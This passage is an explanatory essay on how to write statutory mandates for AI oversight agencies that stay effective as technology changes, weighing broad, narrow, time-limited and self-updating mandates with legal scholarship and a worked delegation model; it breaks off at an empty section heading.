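# Writing legal mandates for AI oversight agencies that survive rapid technical change

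## What a legal mandate contains and how technical change wears it out

A government agency can do only what the law allows. Its mandate is the set of legal provisions that define its purpose, what it covers, what powers it holds and how long it holds them. Legislatures in the United States and Europe have been writing such provisions for artificial intelligence. Drafters describe the AI systems they know, but most of the agency's work will involve systems built after the law was written.

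The shift from predictive to generative AI has already weakened some regulatory methods. For years before ChatGPT appeared, regulators worried mostly about predictive systems, such as software that scores job applicants or borrowers, and designed their methods for them. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, explain why those methods work poorly for generative AI. An auditor can check a credit-scoring model against past borrowers because the model has one task and the auditor already knows who repaid. A general-purpose language model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code, and it behaves differently once a customer has adapted it, so testing the model alone is a weak guide to how it will behave in use. A law that requires an audit before release therefore loses much of its effect, even though its wording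 hasn't changed.

### The parts of a mandate

Statutes control agencies through several kinds of provisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Influence and Control Executive Branch Agencies* groups them by the agency's structure, the authority Congress gives it, the procedures it must follow and its funding. The *Sourcebook* of the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, also records who appoints an agency's leaders and any limits on removing them.

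A finer division is useful for AI law. Suppose Congress creates an AI Safety Office. The alternative wording beside each of its provisions is also hypothetical.

| Part of the mandate | The AI Safety Office's statute | Another choice for the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Reduce the risk that AI systems cause mass casualties | Stop AI systems from helping anyone make biological weapons |
| Coverage trigger | Any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Any AI system on sale in the country |
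| Powers | Demand safety test results, inspect developers, fine them for false reports | License models and forbid release without a licence |
| Procedure | Binding rules only after public notice and comment | Emergency rules that bind at once, with comment afterwards |
| Duration | Eight years, unless Congress renews | No end date |
| Money | $50 million a year, a figure in the statute itself | Fees from AI developers |
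| Appointments | One director, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms | A five-member board with fixed terms |

The coverage trigger, the test that decides which models or firms fall under the law, is the hardest of these to write. Drug law has a natural trigger, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gains leverage over a company when it wants to market a drug. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, points out that AI has no equivalent. A law that reached every company developing an AI system for its own use would treat Walmart as an AI company. Many other firms build no systems themselves but adapt ones they buy. Drafters have tried classes of risk, as in the European Union's AI Act, and have considered commercial release or a firm's place in the supply chain.

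The threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025. AI Now objected that this threshold was just above the largest model then running and so exempted every system in operation. The US bills of 2026 also define frontier models by training compute.

Powers vary just as widely. AI Now's list ranges from subpoenas and industry studies to blocking imports and barring individuals from the industry. AI Now puts most weight on approval before sale, without which the FDA would have little leverage over drug companies. Drafters also choose between "may" and "shall". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies*, a president has discretion, within the law, over how to use permissive authorities. A president who dislikes inspections could therefore prevent them if the AI Safety Office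 "may" inspect developers, but would have to break the law or get it changed if the office "shall" inspect each developer every year.

Each row of the table is a separate decision, so a mandate can be broad in one part and narrow in another. For example, one office could cover every AI system on sale but only have the power to collect incident reports, while another could cover just six developers but have the power to stop any of them from releasing a model. Someone who asks for a "broad" mandate could therefore mean wide coverage or strong powers.

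Wang and Barocas criticize the first combination because general-purpose models have so many uses that a law covering all of them can be based on little except technical properties such as compute, and the rules end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". That criticism is strongest where harm depends on use, as in hiring or lending. It is weaker for the AI Safety Office, whose purpose concerns what a model could help someone do in any setting, though compute is still only a rough guide to that.

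### Delegation and rulemaking

Legislatures rarely write the technical detail themselves. They delegate by granting an agency power to make binding decisions, and that power can be broad or narrow. The Heritage Foundation's *A Note on Administrative Agencies* gives two American examples of broad grants: a power to define and police "unfair methods of competition", and a power to make rules for the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Phrases like these leave nearly all the content to the agency.

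An agency usually supplies that content through rulemaking. Suppose the AI Safety Office's statute requires developers to run "adequate" safety tests, a term that leaves most of the details open. The office would publish a draft rule naming the tests, invite comments from developers and other interested parties, consider them, and issue a final rule that binds developers much as the statute does. A developer who objects can sue, and a court then decides whether the office followed the procedure and stayed within its mandate. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets most of these steps. The office could also publish guidance, which is quicker to write but isn't legally binding.

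Who can fix a detail therefore depends on whether the drafter puts it in the statute or leaves it to rulemaking. The office can replace a useless test through another rulemaking, but only Congress can change the 10²⁶ figure if it turns out to be wrong.

### Policy drift

A law whose text stays the same can have different effects as the world changes. Galvin and Hacker, in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (2019), trace this "policy drift" to a failure to update a policy's rules or structures as social and economic circumstances change. The idea comes from the study of welfare states. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), Jacob Hacker argued that most American social programmes had kept their formal shape since the 1970s while protecting people against a shrinking share of the risks they faced.

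Hacker also argued that drift is often deliberate. Opponents of a popular programme can let it become outdated by blocking the amendments that would keep it current, without having to win a vote to repeal it. Some drift is inadvertent, as Hacker allows, and it can be hard to tell the two apart from outside. An AI developer that resented the AI Safety Office could use the same strategy by lobbying against technical amendments to the office's mandate, which attracts much less notice than lobbying for abolition.

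*Litigating Policy Drift* (2023) distinguishes frozen numbers from frozen categories. In 1934 Congress put a $200 tax, worth more than $4,000 in today's money, on machine guns and some other weapons. The tax was still $200 in 2023, by which time it had stopped deterring many buyers. A frozen category can come to cover less or more over time. American states could once collect sales tax only from companies with a physical presence in the state, and online shopping left many sales outside that category. Laws that take the vote from people with felony convictions covered 1.17 million people in 1976 and 6.1 million in 2016, as imprisonment grew.

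Drift can also make parts of the same statute inconsistent with each other. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) gives the example of the US Clean Air Act. In 1990 Congress set graduated obligations for states with too much ozone in their air and tied each level to the ozone standard then in force. The statute also required the Environmental Protection Agency to revisit that standard regularly. When the agency revised it in 1997, the obligations no longer matched the standard. Drafters who let an agency update one part of a mandate have to check every other part that refers to it.

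Not everyone sees drift as a defect. *Litigating Policy Drift* finds no neutral standard for when a law ought to change, since one side may call a law outdated while the other calls it stable. Purpose clauses help a little because they give both sides a stated goal to judge the law against.

### Four ways a mandate fails

Lyria Bennett Moses's *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) sorts the legal problems that follow a new technology into four kinds: calls for special laws, uncertainty about how old rules apply, rules that now cover too much or too little, and rules whose original reason has gone. The paper is about legal rules in general. An agency's coverage can fail in these ways, but an agency can also lose its authority or its means.

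A mandate catches too little when the technology it was meant to regulate moves outside its definition. If a developer finds a better training method and uses only 4 × 10²⁵ operations to build a model as dangerous as any the AI Safety Office regulates, the office has no power over it. Bennett Moses distinguishes this kind of accident from the loopholes tax lawyers design to escape a rule, since engineers mostly invent things for other reasons. Some developers will fall below a published compute threshold through ordinary progress, and others will aim for just below it.

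A definition can also fail by covering things that pose no danger. As computing gets cheaper, a weather-forecasting firm may exceed 10²⁶ operations without building anything that could help a terrorist. It must then file reports and admit inspectors, who have less time left for the models that worried Congress. Since cheaper computing and better methods tend to arrive together, one fixed number can cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones in the same year.

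Legal authority can also lapse. The AI Safety Office closes after eight years unless Congress acts, regardless of the state of the risk, and loses its power to demand test results. Bodies without a statute are even more vulnerable. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models, began as an administrative creation. Courts can also take away part of an agency's authority by reading its statute more narrowly than the agency did.

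Finally, an agency can keep all its authority but lose the resources to use it. *Litigating Policy Drift* cites the federal agency that enforces the US minimum wage and overtime law, which has as many investigators as it had in 1948 but six times the caseload. Enforcement can weaken this way without any legislator voting for it. The AI Safety Office's $50 million would also fall behind the agency's workload, since inflation shrinks it every year while the number of covered models grows. Fees avoid that problem because they grow with the industry, but they can make an agency dependent on the companies it oversees. AI Now cites a 2022 estimate that company fees pay for 65 percent of the FDA's work, under terms that the FDA negotiates with those companies every five years.

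Fixing one of these failures can make another worse. If Congress lowers the compute threshold to cover efficient developers, the agency must also oversee more harmless models on the same budget. If Congress removes the end date to prevent a lapse, a bad definition can stay in force indefinitely.

### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Scholars call the general difficulty the pacing problem. In a much-quoted line from *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), Larry Downes wrote that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Downes was rather pleased about this, as *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) notes, but most scholars of technology policy are worried. Marchant and colleagues' volume shares that worry. It argues that regulations reflect a technology as it was when they were written,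 and that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to react as the technology keeps changing. Its measurements are mostly of technology, such as computing power and the speed of DNA sequencing. Its evidence about the law consists of examples like the ozone ladder, which show that the problem occurs but not how often.

Bennett Moses is skeptical of the image of law racing to keep up with technology, because it implies that each has a measurable position. Most inventions, such as the electric can opener, require no new law, but problems arise when a technology makes new conduct possible. She also doubts that better drafting can solve these problems, since a "technology-neutral" statute may treat today's technologies fairly and still fail with tomorrow's. She looks instead to the whole system of agencies, courts and law reform bodies. For an AI mandate, this means that deciding who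 may revise the law is at least as important as wording the definition.

Timing is a separate problem, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people could control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). In its first year, the AI Safety Office might lack solid evidence about which models could help a terrorist. By its eighth, hospitals and banks might depend on those models, and an order to withdraw one would also cause harm.

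Genus and Stirling complain that writers constantly cite Collingridge's dilemma but seldom read on to what he proposed. He wanted decision-makers to prefer choices they could easily correct, keep several technical options open, and manage entrenchment, in which a technology becomes too embedded to alter. His advice about technologies also applies to statutes. A law that Congress passes early rests on thin evidence, and it becomes difficult to change as firms build their compliance departments around it and officials build their careers on it.

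### Four views

Supporters of a broad mandate want the legislature to state a goal and let the agency decide what to cover and how to act, so that it can respond to a new kind of system without waiting for a new law.

Supporters of a narrow mandate distrust open-ended regulation, so they want the statute to name the technology, the harms or the permitted actions and to allow nothing else. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes this distrust further and favors the general-purpose tools of the common law over special statutes for each new technology.

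Supporters of a time-limited mandate want the law to expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so that someone has to re-examine the drafters' assumptions.

Supporters of a self-updating mandate want the statute to allow or require the agency to revise specific parts, such as a compute threshold, while the legislature keeps the rest fixed.

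## The case for a broad mandate

Supporters' first argument for a broad mandate is that an agency can adapt to technical change faster than Congress can. Officials who test AI models for a living will notice a change in the technology before most legislators do, and they can respond with a new rule. Congress needs floor time and, in the Senate, usually 60 of 100 votes. A statute that sets only the goal lets the officials change the means without waiting for Congress to amend the law.

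Farhang (2021) found that Congress, in an era of party polarization, has enacted a growing volume of significant regulatory policy in fewer laws. An AI agency can therefore expect an occasional large statute and a long wait for the next one, during which a compute threshold set in the first can go out of date.

### Why legislators who disagree might still delegate

*Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel 2012, in print 2014) presents a mathematical model in which a legislature too divided to amend a law still hands the job to an agency.

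The model has two periods and four players: the median legislator, who has as many colleagues on one side as on the other; a "pivot" on each side of the median; and the agency. Any new law needs both pivots' consent, which represents supermajority rules such as the Senate filibuster. Each player has a favorite outcome and loses the square of the distance between that outcome and the actual one.

The outcome is *x = p + ω*, where *p* is the policy the agency carries out and *ω* is the state of the world. In the first period *ω* is zero. Before the second it moves up or down by *γ* with equal probability, and everyone sees the result. The median can propose a bill in each period, and the old statute stays in force if either pivot rejects the bill. A statute can dictate one policy or let the agency choose from a range.

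Callander and Krehbiel model drift and delegation separately, then together. Without drift, the legislature never delegates, because it can predict what the agency would do and gains nothing by leaving the choice open. With drift but no power to delegate, the legislature never amends a law that starts well between the two pivots, because any correction would make one of them worse off. With both, the pivots vote to delegate if the agency's own views are moderate enough.

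The two pivots agree because neither knows in the first period which way the world will move. Because losses are squared, large misses hurt much more than small ones, so each pivot will accept a steady outcome slightly off their favorite to avoid the swings. A promise among legislators to amend the law after the shock would fail, because the pivot who gained from the shock would refuse to vote for the amendment. Delegation makes the bargain hold because the supermajority rule that would have blocked the amendment now stops either pivot from taking back the agency's power.

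The agency in this model knows nothing that the legislators don't, so the argument for a broad mandate doesn't depend on the agency's expertise. The argument is stronger if the agency understands the technology better than the legislators do.

### A simplified example

This example uses invented numbers and leaves out most of the model. The regulatory burden on AI developers runs from 0 (none) to 100 (the heaviest possible). The median legislator wants 50, and a change passes only if legislators at 40 and 60 both agree. The agency wants 55 and can always reach it. Congress has set the law at 50 with a fixed compute threshold, and the burden rises as cheaper computing pushes more firms over that threshold.

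| Upward drift | Outcome if nobody acts | Outcome after the best law that can pass | Outcome under the agency | Median prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53 | 53 (nothing passes) | 55 | The old law |
| 8 | 58 | 58 (nothing passes) | 55 | The agency |
| 12 | 62 | 58 | 55 | The agency |
| 17 | 67 | 53 | 55 | A new law |
| 25 | 75 | 50 | 55 | A new law |

Up to a drift of 10 points, the legislator at 60 likes every step and blocks any correction. A drift of 12 points puts the outcome at 62, two points past what that legislator wants. The legislator will then accept a law that brings the outcome down to 58, which is also two points away, but nothing lower, so the median proposes 58. For any drift *d* between 10 and 20, the best law the median can pass gives an outcome of 70 − *d*.

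The median therefore prefers delegation when the drift is between 5 and 15 points. Below 5, the outdated law is still closer to 50 than the agency would be. Above 15, the legislature can get closer to 50 than the agency would, and from 20 it can restore 50 exactly. Moderate drift harms the median most because it is big enough to matter and someone with a veto still benefits from it. Jacob Hacker's account of deliberate drift in welfare policy fits this pattern.

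Whether Congress would delegate in advance is a harder question. Suppose the drift could be 8 points in either direction. By Callander and Krehbiel's formula, both pivots accept an agency with a completely free hand only if its favorite outcome lies between

*r* − √((*r* − *s*)² + *γ*²/2) and *l* + √((*s* − *l*)² + *γ*²/2),

where *l* and *r* are the pivots' favorite outcomes and *s* is the existing law. With 40, 60 and 50, and a *γ* of 8, the range runs from about 48.5 to 51.5. An agency at 55 falls outside it, and the legislator at 40 would vote no.

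The bargain can still pass if the statute limits the agency's power. Suppose it allows any policy up to 51, so the agency starts at 51. If outcomes then shift up by 8, the agency cuts its policy to 47 and gets the 55 it wants. If they shift down by 8, the agency cannot raise its policy above 51, so the outcome is 43. Over the two periods, each pivot's expected squared loss falls from 264 to 238 and the median's from 64 to 38, so all three vote yes.

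In the main case that Callander and Krehbiel analyze, the median legislator proposes limits on almost every possible agency, even where the pivotal legislators would have accepted unlimited discretion. The limits bring outcomes closer to the median's view but also let them vary again. A legislature that behaved like the one in the model would usually give an agency discretion within set limits.

### When legislatures delegate in practice

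Epstein and O'Halloran tested a related theory on real statutes. They compare Congress to a firm deciding whether to make a part or buy it. Congress can write the details of a policy in its committees, which takes time and encourages members to trade favors, or it can leave them to an agency, which may use its freedom in ways Congress dislikes. In their theory, legislators choose whichever option hurts their chances of re-election less.

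In *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) measured how much discretion 257 important federal laws from 1947 to 1992 gave the executive branch. They calculated the share of each law's major provisions that gave the executive a choice, then reduced that share in proportion to how many of fourteen kinds of constraint the law contained, such as spending limits, reporting duties and expiry dates. For example, a law with 20 major provisions, 10 of which give the executive a choice, starts at 50 percent. If it contains seven of the fourteen constraints, its score falls to 25 percent.

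The average score was only 18 percent. Twenty-five laws delegated nothing, many of them on taxes, Social Security and the minimum wage, where legislators can win credit by writing the details themselves. The 1958 act on aeronautics and space and several laws on pollution and health research had some of the highest scores. Laws scored about 4 points lower when no single party controlled both chambers and the presidency. Laws in complex fields scored higher. Epstein and O'Halloran identified these fields mainly by how many hearings the responsible committee held, which is a rough measure because committees also hold hearings on subjects that are merely controversial.

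In "Laws, Institutions, and Policymaking Processes," the closing chapter of *Deliberate Discretion?*, Huber and Shipan (2002) contrast Idaho, which set up managed care for its Medicaid patients with a short, vague law, with Texas, which wrote a long, specific one. Ireland passed a precise law against sexual harassment, and Germany passed an ambiguous one. The book's evidence comes from Medicaid laws in the American states and labor laws in Europe. It measures discretion by the length of a statute, on the premise that more words leave officials less freedom.

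According to Wikisum's *Huber and Shipan*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, the theory predicts that politicians delegate more when issues are technically complex and when they have other ways to control officials. It predicts less delegation when politicians disagree with the agency or when the legislature has the capacity to write detailed laws itself. Huber and Shipan conclude that differences between statutes are "systematic and even predictable". Word counts are a crude measure, though, because countries also differ in drafting habits.

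Both studies partly support the argument for a broad mandate, since legislators delegate more when a subject is technically complex, as AI is. But the studies explain when delegation suits legislators and don't measure whether it gave the public better policy. Shaffer (2021) adds that such research relies on hand-coded laws, so it tends to cover single policy areas or famous statutes. This research therefore reveals little about minor technical amendments, such as a change to a compute threshold.

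Epstein and O'Halloran give some reasons to think detailed statutes can turn out worse than broad ones. They quote the political scientist Terry Moe, who observed that politicians specify an agency's work in "excruciating detail" to keep future rivals from controlling it, and knowingly burden it with structures that make it less effective. Detailed laws don't keep industry out either. Congress wrote exact rates into the 1930 Smoot-Hawley tariff, but left much of the work of choosing them to the industries that stood to gain.

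### Explicit authority and faster rules for AI

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) make the boldest request for a broad AI mandate. They examine a licensing system that would require developers to get government approval at several stages, including training a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and offering online access to it. They also examine a system for classifying dangerous AI research as secret, modeled on the rules for nuclear weapons.

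Mark and Scher argue that no existing US agency has the authority to do either. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary standards and can't impose penalties. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden's 2023 order relied on, exists to secure supplies for national defense, so it is a poor basis for restricting a product. Mark and Scher want Congress to grant the power explicitly, because courts now demand clear authorization for decisions of great economic or political importance. The statute need not list every policy, but it must clearly cover licensing.

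They also want the agency to be able to move quickly. A significant federal rule ordinarily goes to the White House's regulatory review office for up to 90 days, then out for public comment for 30 to 60 days, then back to the White House for up to another 90. These steps can take 210 to 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule, study the comments and revise it. For complex rules, the comment period alone can take 180 days. The Paperwork Reduction Act adds a separate approval process if the agency wants to ask ten or more companies the same questions. Mark and Scher list steps that take 208 days, followed by a 60-day review at the White House budget office, and the agency might have to repeat them whenever it revised its safety requirements.

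Mark and Scher therefore ask Congress to exempt the agency from all three procedures. Agencies can already skip public comment for "good cause", but judges read that exception narrowly. A federal court blocked the COVID-19 mask mandate on public transport in part because health officials had misused the exception.

It would be unusual for Congress to leave an agency free of extra rulemaking procedures. In Epstein and O'Halloran's sample, 79 percent of the laws imposed steps beyond the ordinary ones, and the constraints on agencies grew over the postwar decades. Legislators add procedures partly to keep some control over the power they delegate, so an agency without them would need some other check. Licensing also limits how vague the mandate can be. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a licence to release a model as a possible restraint on speech, which would require clear standards for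 refusal and prompt decisions. A statute that let the agency refuse any model it considered "unsafe", without further standards, would be vulnerable to legal challenge.

### Rules that give audits their content

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI makes a more modest argument that doesn't require licensing. Bullock (2026), *Congress Should Do Something*, compares state AI laws with the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The Illinois law requires frontier developers to undergo audits that meet "generally accepted auditing standards", by auditors with "demonstrated competence", but gives no agency explicit power to define those phrases. Since developers choose and pay their auditors, Bullock expects auditors to compete by being easy to deal with.

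The federal draft would impose similar duties but let officials set the details. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would leave NIST, receive $100 million a year and license private auditors, known as independent verification organizations. It would have to write rules on conflicts of interest, the minimum content of an audit and when an auditor loses its licence. The Commerce Department could set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of the safety documents that developers publish. California's law gives officials no comparable power. As an example of the result, Bullock cites xAI, which complies with the law through a bare-bones safety framework that describes its practices in general terms.

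The duties in this draft are fairly specific, but the center would have broad power to define them. That makes the argument easier to accept than a request for open-ended authority, because Congress still decides that developers must publish and submit to audits. Bullock notes that the draft doesn't make clear what happens when an auditor finds a developer's precautions inadequate. The center might try to stretch its rulemaking power to cover the case, but courts are now skeptical of such stretching, so he would prefer an explicit enforcement provision. He also opposes the draft as written because it would override too many state laws.

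Bullock also argues that officials will act in an emergency even if Congress has given them no suitable mandate. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. The controls were not designed for AI models and gave the company no due process. With a narrow statute, or none, officials may therefore improvise powers rather than hold back, though one episode can't show how often that would happen.

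### When the agency errs or changes its mind

In Callander and Krehbiel's model, the agency always achieves the outcome it aims for, and its goals never change. Neither assumption holds for real agencies, and the simplified example can show how much that matters.

If the drift is 7 points and nothing passes, the median's squared loss is 49. Suppose the agency aims at 55 but misses by 4 points, as often high as low. The outcome is then 59 or 51, and the median's average loss is 41, which is still lower than under the frozen law. If the agency misses by 5 points, the average loss is 50, slightly more than the frozen law's 49. Delegation can therefore be worthwhile even if the agency makes moderate errors, but the case for it weakens as those errors approach the size of the drift the agency is supposed to correct.

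A change in the agency's aims is harder to handle. Suppose a new president appoints a director who wants 60. The outcome moves to 60, and the legislator at 60 blocks any law to reverse it. Gridlock, which had protected a moderate agency, now protects one that the median legislator would never have chosen. If the new director wanted 80, the pivots would agree on a bill to rein in the agency, but a real president could veto it, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. Callander and Krehbiel leave changing preferences and a full treatment of appointments to later work.

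Bullock admits that his case depends on the Commerce Department doing a decent job, and he notes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety. He answers that technical staff and regulatory experience take years to build, so Congress should create the legal framework now and let a more willing administration use it later. This is a good reason to start early but a weaker reason to make every power broad, since a later administration could also be worse and would inherit the same discretion.

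The statute can reduce the risk by setting limits that bind the agency whoever runs it, such as the cap of 51, and by giving its leaders fixed terms. Courts may also hold the agency to its statute, though they may block useful adaptations too. The companies the agency regulates may gradually change its goals. A drafter who chooses a broad mandate therefore has to decide which of the agency's decisions Congress could accept if its opponents were making them.

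## The case for a narrow mandate

A narrow mandate is the simplest way to limit what a bad director can do, because the statute settles decisions the director would otherwise make.

### Who decides how much risk to accept

Reeve Bull (2025), in *The Once and Future Legislature*, divides regulation into four decisions: whether to regulate, how much, what standard achieves that, and whether a particular company has met it. Few people dispute that Congress makes the first decision and an agency makes the last. Bull argues that Congress should also decide how much to regulate, because that means trading one good thing against another. Either Congress or an agency could set the standard.

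Congress would have to say whether the AI Safety Office should act against any model that raises the risk of mass casualties, or only when the danger outweighs the model's value to its users. The office would choose the tests, because its staff know far more than legislators about testing models. But they can't use that knowledge to determine how much medical research is worth giving up for a small reduction in risk.

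Bull wants elected members to answer such questions because voters can remove them. He borrows an explanation of why members avoid these questions from Neomi Rao, a legal scholar who is now a judge. A legislator who votes for a vague law can claim credit if the agency succeeds and blame the agency if it fails, and can win favor with well-connected constituents by asking the agency to go easy on them. Defenders of broad mandates answer that an elected president appoints the agency's leaders. Bull replies that a few hundred presidential staff can't supervise a workforce of millions, and that the White House reviews only a small fraction of the thousands of rules agencies issue each year.

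Specific laws also make clear what companies must do. *Law Proofing the Future*, by the law professor Gregory Dickinson, compares a posted speed limit with a ban on driving at an "unreasonable rate of speed". The posted limit takes more work to write, since someone must pick the number in advance, but it's much easier to follow and enforce. This advantage is greatest when a law covers thousands of businesses, as a law on hiring software would. It matters less for the AI Safety Office if the office oversees six developers, all of which can afford lawyers and can ask the office what the law means.

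Courts can also check an agency more easily against specific instructions. Bull's best example is the law on energy-saving standards for products, which requires the Department of Energy to seek the greatest improvement that is "technologically feasible and economically justified". The statute requires benefits to exceed burdens and lists factors to weigh, including the effect on manufacturers and buyers, so a manufacturer can sue if the department ignores one. A statute that only mentions the public interest gives a court much less to check the agency against. Agencies benefit from clear wording too, since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision stopped judges from deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

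Finally, a narrow mandate limits the damage if Congress gives the AI Safety Office a power it shouldn't have. A mistaken power to fine developers for false reports would lead to some unfair fines, whereas an office wrongly allowed to take "any appropriate measure" might keep a useful model off the market for years.

### How much detail Congress already writes

Skeptics doubt that Congress can write detailed laws on technical subjects. Bull tested this claim for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm that often sues federal agencies. He collected the major rules that agencies issued in 2014 under President Obama and in 2018 under President Trump. Major rules are mostly those with an annual economic effect above $100 million. He chose midterm years because new presidents spend their first year undoing their predecessor's rules and departing presidents rush to lock in their own.

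Two law students then independently read the statutory provisions that the rules cited and recorded 23 features of each. They graded three of the features. "High" meant a number, such as the revenue above which a business is covered, "medium" meant a restriction in words, such as a requirement that a standard be feasible, and "low" meant almost no restriction.

| What the provision specified | High detail | Medium detail | Low detail |
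|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 4.7% | 47.4% | 47.9% |
| Who or what is covered | 7.9% | 44.2% | 47.9% |
| How strict the rules may be | 7.4% | 28.8% | 63.7% |

The other features were mostly procedural. About a third of the statutes set a deadline for issuing the rule, a fifth required the agency to consult another agency, and under a tenth required it to review the rule later.

Bull concludes that Congress gives reasonable detail about half the time and could do so the rest of the time if it wanted to. The first claim depends on a generous standard for the medium rating. In his examples, an instruction to protect public health rates low, while one to protect it against "unreasonable risks" rates medium, though the second still leaves most of the choice to the agency. The percentages also leave out provisions with no substantive direction, which were most of the provisions the students read.

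The second half is weaker still. Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress delegates more in complex fields, so the vague half may contain the harder subjects. Bull answers that a legislature can set a method even where it can't set a number. Congress can't name the right concentration of a pollutant, but it can tell an agency to keep reducing it until further reductions would cost more than they're worth. That is a fair answer for pollution, where economists have long experience estimating costs and benefits, but it is harder to apply to the chance that a new model helps a terrorist, which nobody can yet estimate well.

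The study doesn't measure whether the rules worked. Even if someone matched Bull's grades to later results and found that rules under detailed statutes survived in court more often and needed fewer corrections, the detail might not be the cause. Congress might have written more detail for problems it already understood, and those problems might have produced good rules under any statute. A more convincing study would compare agencies that faced the same problem under laws with different levels of detail. It would count accidents or costs as well as lawsuits, because a court victory shows only that a rule matches its statute, and the statute can be wrong.

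Bull's own example of this is a federal waste law that requires landfill owners to install two or more liners and specifies where to put the system that collects leaking liquid. The required order proved impractical, so the Environmental Protection Agency had to add to the design, which raised costs. Bull would have preferred an instruction to prevent any leak that posed an unreasonable risk to public health, which falls in the middle of his scale.

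### General law instead of a new agency

Dickinson would often prefer no special statute. He argues that people greet a new technology with wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the legislation usually does more harm than the technology. The English Crown first used the printing press to publish its own proclamations. When critics began printing too, the Crown licensed printers, required approval before publication and let the Star Chamber, a royal court, punish offenders with prison and mutilation. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile crime, the Senate held hearings, and publishers accepted a strict code to avoid regulation.

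His elevator example is closer to ordinary safety law. A New York department store installed a passenger elevator in 1857 and removed it because customers wouldn't ride in it. Courts handled accidents under the duty to take reasonable care, while legislatures wrote special rules for elevators. Many states barred anyone under 18 from operating an elevator that moved faster than 200 feet per minute. Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

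Dickinson thinks general law can handle AI in the same way. He cites a Georgia case in which a telephone directory printed a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". The shop could sue for libel although nobody had meant to write the insult. The law needs no new principle for a chatbot's false accusation either. If a self-driving car crashes and nobody can find the defect in its software, a court could make the manufacturer pay without proof of fault, or presume negligence and let the company rebut it.

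These examples rest on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that much useful knowledge is scattered among individuals and no central body can collect it. Legislators who regulate early have to guess, and they rely on the largest companies for information. Dickinson therefore wants courts to adapt general rules case by case and innovation to stay legal until it demonstrably causes harm.

In testimony for a 2024 hearing on "White House Overreach on AI", Adam Thierer argued for giving existing agencies money and training before creating a new one. He counts 436 federal departments, many of them already looking at AI in their own fields. The United States relied on existing laws and regulators when computers spread, and never created a "Federal Computer Commission". Thierer also wants regulators to judge AI systems by what they do rather than what goes into them, which would rule out using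 training compute to decide which systems a mandate covers.

This case is strong for harms that existing law already recognizes, such as fraud, libel and discrimination. The historical evidence for it is weaker. Dickinson chose technologies that now look harmless, and none of them could have killed thousands of people at once. Some of the special elevator statutes required safety clutches and automatic doors, which don't seem like products of panic. He also doesn't separate the statutes' effect on safety from the effect of lawsuits or better engineering.

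His preferred law also depends partly on a broad mandate. For manipulative website design, he relies on the Federal Trade Commission Act, whose ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices gives the agency very open-ended power. That fits his view that general standards last longer than specific rules, but fits badly with his warnings about officials who choose targets for political reasons.

The larger problem for an AI Safety Office to address is that courts act after someone is hurt. The threat of a lawsuit can make a company careful, but only up to the amount it could pay, and no developer could pay for a pandemic. Existing agencies lack some of the powers needed to prevent such harm. Mark and Scher found none with clear authority to license frontier models, and requiring developers to hand over test results would also need a statute.

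### Rules that are too broad and too narrow

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group that favors light regulation, objects to AI-specific rules because AI is a general-purpose technology, like electric power. A single rule for so many uses prohibits some beneficial ones and misses some harmful ones, which economists call targeting errors. ICLE would rather governments apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while evidence accumulates, because waiting leaves them free to choose a better rule later.

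Its examples come from older rules whose writers assumed a human operator. A federal standard requires cars to have a foot control that activates the brakes. In January 2018 General Motors asked for exemptions for a self-driving car. Regulators took 15 months just to invite public comment, and the company withdrew the request in 2020 before they had decided. The standard was sensible when every car had a driver, and no legislator or official ever decided to apply it to a car without one.

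ICLE's argument therefore counts against narrow definitions as much as against broad regulation. Statutes that name a technology precisely are the most likely to miss their target when the technology changes. The AI Safety Office's compute threshold has the same weakness.

A drafter can write a narrow mandate by specifying the harm and the agency's powers while defining the technology broadly. For example, the agency might cover any AI system that gives substantial help in making a biological weapon, and have power only to demand tests and order fixes. The drawback is that nobody knows which systems the law covers until someone has tested them, whereas a developer can check whether a model will exceed a compute threshold before training starts.

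ICLE also offers commercial spaceflight as a model of narrow powers. In 2004 Congress let the Federal Aviation Administration license commercial human spaceflights and investigate accidents, but barred it from writing safety rules for the people on board until 2023 unless there was a serious incident. Operators had to tell passengers the risks in writing. ICLE credits the law with helping a new industry grow, but doesn't compare this with what would have happened under ordinary safety rules. The limits also suited spaceflight because the passengers had agreed to the risk, whereas people who might be killed in an AI-assisted attack have not.

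### Neutral wording and what it reaches

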